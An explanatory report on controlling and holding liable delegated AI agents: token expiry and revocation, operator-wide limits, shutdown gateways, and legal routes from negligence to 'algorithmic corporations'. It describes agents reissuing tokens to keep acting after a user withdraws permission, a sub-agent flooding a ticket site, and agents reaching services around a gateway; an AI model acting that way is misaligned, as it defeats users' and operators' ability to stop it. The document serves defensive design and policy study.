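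Tokens that agents issue to one another can extend this period. Suppose the assistant's token has ten minutes left when Ana withdraws her permission. Just before it expires, the assistant gives a sub-agent a new ten-minute token, and the sub-agent later does the same for another agent. Agents can then keep acting on Ana's permission for 30 minutes after she withdraws it. If nine agents work throughout, they can take 540 actions. Two agents that kept giving each other new tokens could continue indefinitely.

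A child token should never expire later than its parent. Macaroons can enforce this automatically, because a recipient can't remove the original expiry time. Otherwise, the site has to check the expiry time of every token in the chain.

Several methods can shorten the delay further. The table assumes that the same nine agents work for an hour and that no child token outlives its parent.

| Method | Most actions after withdrawal | Contacts with the issuer per hour |
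|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute tokens, checked offline | 180 | 54 |
| One-minute tokens, checked offline | 18 | 540 |
| Ten-minute tokens that allow five uses each | 45 | 216 |
| Online check before every action | Only those already past the check | 1,080 |

Online checks with the issuer come closest to stopping the agents immediately, but the issuer must always be available. If it goes down, a site must either turn away legitimate agents or accept tokens that Ana may have withdrawn. The issuer may also learn which sites her agents visit. Shorter token lifetimes reduce the harm from a late withdrawal without requiring a check for every request.

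An agent can't get around a limit on uses by working faster. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compared four methods in a simulation with 100 calls per time step. Tokens that lasted 60 steps allowed 6,000 unauthorised calls, checks on use allowed 2,400, and cancellation messages sent immediately allowed 500 because they took five steps to arrive. A limit of 50 uses allowed 50 calls. These results mostly follow from the delays Parakhin chose, so they illustrate the arithmetic and don't measure how real services perform.

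A use limit also needs an expiry time, or a slow agent could save its remaining uses for next month. If ten sites accept the same token and each counts only its own visits, the agent can use a five-use token 50 times. The sites would need a shared count, much as Ana's agents need a shared balance.

A delay also matters less for some actions than for others. The ticket site could accept offline checks for seat maps and require an online check before each payment. The Authority Protocol similarly allows recently stored status information for small payments to known sellers, but requires a live check for a new seller or a payment that can't be reversed.

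Cancelling tokens may also fail to stop work already in progress. If the payment agent has already put Ana's order in a queue, the order can go through even after the agent loses its access. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) therefore tracks both the agents and the work they sent out under the old permission. The site could check Ana's permission again when her order reaches the front of the queue.

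### When a sub-agent serves several users

Revocation can also affect people who haven't withdrawn their permission. Suppose Ana and Ben manage a group booking, and either may authorise an agent to view it. Both have authorised the same search agent through their own assistants, and the search agent has passed some of its work to a comparison agent at another company. Ana then withdraws her permission.

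If the system cancels the search agent and every agent below it, Ben loses both agents. VERA cancels one handover of authority instead of a whole agent. It treats all the handovers as a map and cancels only the agents that no longer have any valid path back to a person who authorised them:

$$T=R(G)\setminus R(G\setminus\{e\})$$

Here $G$ is the map, $e$ is the handover that Ana withdrew, $R$ gives the agents that still have a valid path, and $T$ is the set of agents to cancel. Ben's path still reaches the search agent and, through it, the comparison agent, so both can continue. If Ben had never authorised the search agent, both would lose access, including the one at the other company.

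Liu and colleagues tested VERA by replaying 500 runs of agent workflows they had set up. In 320 withdrawals, a shared agent still had authority from another source. VERA kept that agent working every time, while a method that cancelled everything below the withdrawn handover never did. A method limited to one company missed agents at other companies in all 880 cases where the cancellation should have crossed a company boundary. These outcomes follow from how each method works, so the tests mainly show that the software applies VERA's rule correctly.

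If Ana and Ben withdraw at the same time, the system has to consider both withdrawals together. If it handled them separately, each withdrawal would leave the other person's path in place, so the system would cancel neither agent. In tests on random maps, handling such withdrawals separately missed at least one agent about 21% of the time.

VERA's rule suits a booking that either person can authorise, but not one that needs both people's consent. The system also has to keep different permissions apart. If the search agent works for Ben on an unrelated errand, his permission must not let it keep using Ana's card after she withdraws hers. VERA records which permission each handover covers, so a site could make this distinction. But VERA doesn't provide a way to notify sites of a withdrawal, and a site that hasn't been told of Ana's will still accept her agents.

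### Limits on the operator's total

Hundreds of an operator's agents could act together against one site while each stayed within its own user's limit. Limits must therefore also apply to the operator's total activity.

An operator with 10,000 customers could use the ticket site's entire capacity of 20,000 requests a minute without any customer exceeding 120 an hour. The site could set a ceiling for the operator, but a ceiling set too low would cut off customers who had done nothing wrong, as in the example of Ezra. If the operator normally sends 2,000 requests a minute, a ceiling of 6,000 would rarely affect its customers and would still leave 14,000 for everyone else.

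A site can count only the traffic it receives. If 1,000 agents each visit a different site, the traffic at every site may look ordinary, and only the operator can see the total. Operators also run agents for their own purposes, such as testing. No customer's allowance limits these agents, so the operator needs to cap them too.

The agents themselves shouldn't control that ceiling. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes limits that the surrounding software sets at the start of a session and the agents can't raise. These include limits on computing costs, the number of irreversible actions and how far agents may pass on a task. But an operator that runs 1,000 sessions also needs a limit across all of them, or it repeats the problem of Ana's copied €200. If it runs agents in three data centres, it must also divide the total between the centres or make them reserve from a shared balance.

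The operator also needs a way to stop every agent quickly. If 1,000 agents each make 20 requests a minute and hold tokens that last ten minutes, they can make up to 200,000 more requests after the operator withdraws permission. The operator could route all their traffic through a gateway and close it, which would block new requests without waiting for any token to expire. This works only if the agents have no other way to reach outside services, such as a password and a direct internet connection.

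## Who pays when an agent or its sub-agent causes harm?

Shutting down a runaway agent doesn't compensate anyone for the damage it has done. Suppose the company that runs Ana's search agent gets a setting wrong, and one of its sub-agents floods a small ticket site with requests on the morning of a big sale. The site goes down for three hours, costing its owner €100,000. She has complete logs and knows the name of every company involved, but she doesn't know which of them has to pay her, if any.

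Identity binding gives her a party to sue. To recover the money, she also needs a legal rule that makes that party responsible, and the party has to be able to pay.

### Four parties and four legal routes

Contract law enforces promises, but usually only between the parties who made them. Negligence law makes people pay for harm they should have foreseen and could have prevented with reasonable care. Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by their defective products, often without proof of carelessness. Agency law makes a principal liable for some of what an agent does on the principal's behalf.

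| Party | Most likely route | What could defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| User | Contract with the site, or negligence in instructing the agent | The instruction was ordinary and the harm unforeseeable |
| Operator | Contract with the user, or negligence in running the agent | It took reasonable care, or its terms cap what it owes |
| Developer | Product liability, or negligence if it ignored a known flaw | The product wasn't defective, or the law doesn't cover this kind of loss |
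| Platform | Contract with its customers, or negligence in running the site | The harm came from software it didn't control |

The flooded site has no contract with the search company, so its best claim is probably negligence. But that claim may fail, because many courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses.

If Ana's assistant buys the wrong seats, she can seek compensation from its operator under their contract. If the contract caps the operator's liability at a year's subscription and she pays €20 a month, she could recover all of a €195 loss but only €240 of a €5,000 one, unless consumer law overrides the cap. She probably can't cancel the order just because she never saw it. In most American states, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows software to form a contract even if no person reviewed its terms.

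### Air Canada's chatbot

Courts allow negligence claims for some financial losses, including those caused by careless statements. Jake Moffatt made such a claim after booking a flight to Toronto when his grandmother died. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told him that he could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards.

In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$650.88, roughly the difference between the two fares, according to Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man*. The Canadian law firm Lerners says the tribunal found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and negligently made an inaccurate statement, and that he lost money by relying on it.

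Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal replied that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website (Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, message to a mailing list for lawyers).

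Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on people's liability for pre-programmed tools. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. The facts were also simple, because the airline's own software had misinformed its own customer. The same reasoning would cover a ticket site whose chatbot promised Ana a refund. If her assistant misread the site's refund policy instead, the site would have done nothing wrong. She would have to argue that the assistant's operator, like Air Canada, is responsible for what its software tells its customers.

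### The "autonomous AI" defence

California has since limited a similar defence through the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), approved that October. Under the section it added to the state's Civil Code, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The definition of AI, as published in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, includes systems whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments", which seems broad enough to cover an agent that clicks through a website.

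Under ordinary agency law, a principal's liability depends partly on how much control the principal has over the agent. Kolt (2026) warns in *Governing AI Agents* that operators could therefore avoid liability by failing to control their agents.

California's law doesn't by itself make anyone liable, and Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls its prohibition narrow. The ticket site would still have to prove that the search company was careless. The search company couldn't defend itself by saying that its sub-agent decided on its own to flood the site, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the flood, or that the site's owner was partly at fault for neglecting her servers. The law also applies to Ana, because she used the agent.

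When several careless parties share the blame for an economic loss, California generally lets the victim collect the full amount from any one of them, and that party can then seek contributions from the others. If the search company is bankrupt, the site can therefore still collect from Ana's operator, provided the operator was also negligent. The rule doesn't help the site if the search company was the only careless party.

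### Defective agents in Europe

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and doesn't require claimants to prove carelessness. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, so the developer of a defective agent counts as its manufacturer. An operator that sells the agent under its own name or substantially changes it can also count as the manufacturer.

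An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if it is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. Companies can't exclude this liability in their terms.

The directive compensates only individuals, and only for certain kinds of harm, including injury, damage to private property, and the loss of data they don't use professionally. Ana may have a claim if a defective agent destroys her photo collection, but not if it chooses bad seats. The ticket site can't claim for its lost sales because it isn't an individual. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which is the kind of agent many people would run on their own laptops.

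### When an agent appoints a sub-agent

Under established agency law, a human agent who appoints a sub-agent is responsible to the client for what the sub-agent does. Suppose Ana hires a travel agent, who asks a local broker to buy her tickets, and the broker loses her money. If the broker is a sub-agent, the travel agent is responsible to Ana for what the broker did, so she doesn't have to find or assess the broker herself.

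An agent normally may not appoint a sub-agent. Kolt describes two exceptions from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law. The first applies when something the principal said or did gives the agent good reason to believe that the principal consents. The second applies in an emergency or other unforeseen situation, when the agent can't reach the principal and must act to protect the principal's interests.

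These rules don't apply directly to software, because a legal agent must be a person or organisation that can hold rights and owe duties. Kolt uses agency law only as a guide to the problems that AI agents raise. Ana's assistant is not her legal agent, but the company that runs it might be, if it has agreed to act on her behalf and under her control.

The rule on responsibility works fairly well when applied to companies. If Ana's operator chooses the search company, the operator should answer to her for the search company's mistakes, since she had no part in the choice. If her assistant only makes five copies of itself on the operator's servers, no second company is involved, and the operator should answer for all five.

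Consent is harder to establish. Ana asked for tickets and said nothing about other companies. Her operator could include a general consent clause in its terms, though few people would read it. A mandate stating whether the assistant may pass on the task would be better evidence of what she wanted. The emergency exception should rarely apply, because an assistant can message her within a second. Even if she is in a meeting and doesn't reply before the tickets sell out, missing a concert is hardly an emergency.

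The search company may also deny that it is anyone's sub-agent. It could say it sells search results to the operator and never agreed to act for Ana. The Restatement acknowledges that such relationships can be ambiguous and that a party can change roles during a transaction.

This kind of sub-agent rule covers what the operator owes Ana, so it doesn't help the flooded ticket site. Under the Restatement, principals are liable for harm to outsiders if they authorised or later approved the wrongful act, or if they were negligent in choosing, training or supervising the agent. By analogy, if Ana's operator had hired a search company known for flooding websites, the operator might be liable to the ticket site.

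### Why software needs different incentives

Delegation is one of four problems that Kolt finds with both human and AI agents, along with information, authority and loyalty. His main example is a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform. The user doesn't say which platform to use, what to sell or how to attract customers. A human agent would have to work out what the user reasonably wanted, and sometimes ask.

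A human agent must also tell the principal important facts that the agent knows or should know. That duty is hard to apply to a model because researchers can't yet reliably determine what a model "knows". The duty of loyalty is also difficult to apply because an AI agent, even if it has no interests of its own, could use a customer's confidential information to train its developer's next model. Kolt suggests requiring agents to disclose such conflicts, and perhaps presuming disloyalty until the agent can show how an action served the user.

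The law usually encourages human agents to behave well through their desire to be paid and to avoid being sued. Money may not motivate software, and much of the harm software causes comes from incompetence rather than disloyalty. Giving an AI agent its own financial stake could create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent.

Kolt would therefore divide liability among people and companies according to their ability to prevent the harm and to pay for it. Ana could have done almost nothing to prevent the flood, but the search company could have capped its agents' requests. The model's developer may have far more money, but probably knew nothing about the faulty setting. Under these criteria, the search company would be the first choice to hold liable, but the criteria conflict if it has no money.

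If courts hold a specialised medical agent to a stricter standard than a general one, wealthy developers may avoid building medical agents and leave the work to companies with fewer resources. Courts usually limit liability to foreseeable harm, but Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents whose behaviour is highly unpredictable.

### Why perfect tracing may not be enough

Suppose the search company is really one person with €10,000 in assets. If a victim has probability $p$ of tracing the harm to someone with assets $A$, and the harm is $H$, that person's expected payment is

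$$E=p\times\min(H,A)$$

This assumes the victim wins every case she can trace. If the harm is €100,000, the chance of tracing it is 20%, and the defendant has only €10,000, the expected payment is 0.2 × €10,000, or €2,000. Perfect tracing would raise it only to €10,000.

Suppose the flood was certain to happen without a safeguard. If the safeguard cost €5,000, the search company's owner would lose money by buying it when victims trace only 20% of cases, but would save money if they traced every case, so better identification would prevent the harm. If it cost €15,000, it would still be worth buying overall to avoid €100,000 of damage, but the owner would have no financial reason to buy it even if victims traced every case.

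| Who is liable | Money available | Expected payment with 20% tracing | With perfect tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with €10,000 | €10,000 | €2,000 | €10,000 |
| Same person with €50,000 of insurance | €60,000 | €12,000 | €60,000 |
| Operator with €5 million | €5 million | €20,000 | €100,000 |

A court could make up for poor tracing by multiplying damages. If victims trace one case in five, awards of five times the harm would bring the large operator's expected payment back to €100,000, but would not change the expected payment of the person with only €10,000.

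### Insurance, bonds and operator liability

Insurance makes more money available to victims, but it encourages care only if careful customers pay less. Suppose a search company has a 1% chance each year of causing a claim for the full €50,000, and victims trace every case. The insurer expects to pay €500 a year. A safeguard that halves the risk would save the insurer €250 a year, which it could pass on as a lower premium. If the insurer can't check whether the safeguard is working, it has to charge everyone the same.

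Agents that share a model are harder to insure because they can fail at the same time. An insurer with 1,000 such customers would expect ten claims a year, costing €500,000. If one faulty model update caused 400 customers' agents to flood websites on the same day, the claims would come to €20 million. The insurer might then exclude shared failures, which would leave victims without cover when the damage was greatest.

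A bond is money that an operator sets aside in advance and loses if its agent causes harm. It can solve much of the tracing problem. If a site accepts only agents with a bond attached to their credentials, it can claim the bond without learning the operator's name. A neutral party must decide disputes, though, or the site could keep the bonds of agents that did nothing wrong.

A person with €10,000 can't post a €100,000 bond. A guarantor might provide the rest, but would charge a fee and face the same problems as an insurer. A large compulsory bond would also exclude people like Ana who run a harmless agent at home. A deposit of a few hundred euros seems reasonable for an agent that compares ticket prices, but it would cover only a tiny part of the loss from the flood.

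Another option is to make operators pay for harm their agents cause, even without proof of carelessness. An operator can see its agents' total activity, cap it and spread the cost of accidents among customers. If it has a million customers and its agents cause €2 million of harm a year, full compensation costs €2 per customer per year. But an operator that bears every loss may refuse useful tasks that carry some risk. The rule also helps little when the operator is an individual with few assets.

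In the survey by the fraud-prevention vendor SEON, most American adults said they would blame the company behind an agent for fraud. This offers some support for holding operators responsible, but the survey doesn't distinguish the operator from the developer, and people might answer differently about an honest mistake or an agent they had instructed badly.

### A Medicare portal accessed in June

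Large companies can usually pay, but it may still take months to trace an agent's act to them. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for older people. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the government learned of it on September 10.

The government learned of the access at least 72 days after it happened and at least ten days after OpenAI did. The operator's own records were not enough to alert it at once. A company's fame and wealth therefore don't guarantee that it will trace such access promptly, though these dates don't show how much of the delay was spent investigating.

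Such a delay can make a claim harder to prove. If the flooded ticket site deletes its logs after 30 days and the search company reports the faulty setting after 72 days, the site may no longer be able to show which requests caused the crash. The search company would then hold the best evidence against itself. Requiring operators to notify affected sites within a few days would help, as would requiring them to preserve records once they suspect harm. Neither requirement would help if the operator didn't notice the problem.

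### A company run by AI agents

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that tracing every harm to a person would not be enough, because that person might be bankrupt or abroad, or might have taken every reasonable precaution. They want the law to act on AI agents as well, through an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people would own and AI agents would run.

Suppose Ana starts an A-corp with €500 to handle her shopping:

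1. **Registration:** She registers as its owner. The A-corp can hold money, make contracts and go to court in its own name.
2. **Control:** Her assistant receives the A-corp's main digital key. It can issue narrower tokens to other agents, such as one that allows the payment agent to spend €200.
3. **Checks:** The ticket site compares the payment agent's signature and permissions with a public registry before accepting an order.
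4. **Liability:** Anything an agent does with a valid token counts as the A-corp's own act. If the agent causes harm, the victim can sue the A-corp for its €500.

Ana would normally lose no more than she had invested. Courts could make her pay more if she had deliberately given the A-corp too little money, mixed its funds with her own, used it for fraud, or told it to do something wrong.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an AI agent's act to a person, from "thick" identity, which identifies the agents that pursue the same goals. Thick identity matters because a penalty works only if it affects whoever made the decision, just as fining one twin won't deter the other unless she cares about her sister.

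Courts wouldn't have to work out thick identity themselves. AI agents need money and computing power to achieve their goals, and an A-corp loses both when it pays damages. Its managing agent would have a reason to give broad permissions only to agents it trusted. A-corps that trusted the wrong agents would run out of money, and those that remained would tend to act as coherent units.

Kolt doubts that agents respond to incentives in the way this theory requires. Arbel and colleagues reply that an agent only has to recognise that losing resources would prevent it from reaching its goal. It doesn't need to feel fear or want money. That is plausible for an agent that manages a warehouse for years, but much less plausible for Ana's assistant, because a fine can't obstruct its goal once it has bought the tickets.

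Other critics worry that companies run by algorithms would mainly be useful to criminals, or that A-corps would gain control of much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues answer that A-corps would have to disclose their owners, and that governments could tax, regulate or dissolve them. They accept that voluntary registration wouldn't protect strangers, since someone hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check its credentials first. They would eventually require A-corps for agents that take significant public actions, and penalise businesses that deal with unregistered agents.

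If the search company were an A-corp with €10,000, the flooded ticket site could identify it immediately but, because of limited liability, might recover only a tenth of its loss. Arbel and colleagues are open to making owners pay more if experience shows this is necessary. A legislature could also require A-corps to hold enough money or insurance to cover the harm they might cause. But an ordinary company with the same insurance would protect the site nearly as well, and the law would not have to let AI agents run companies.
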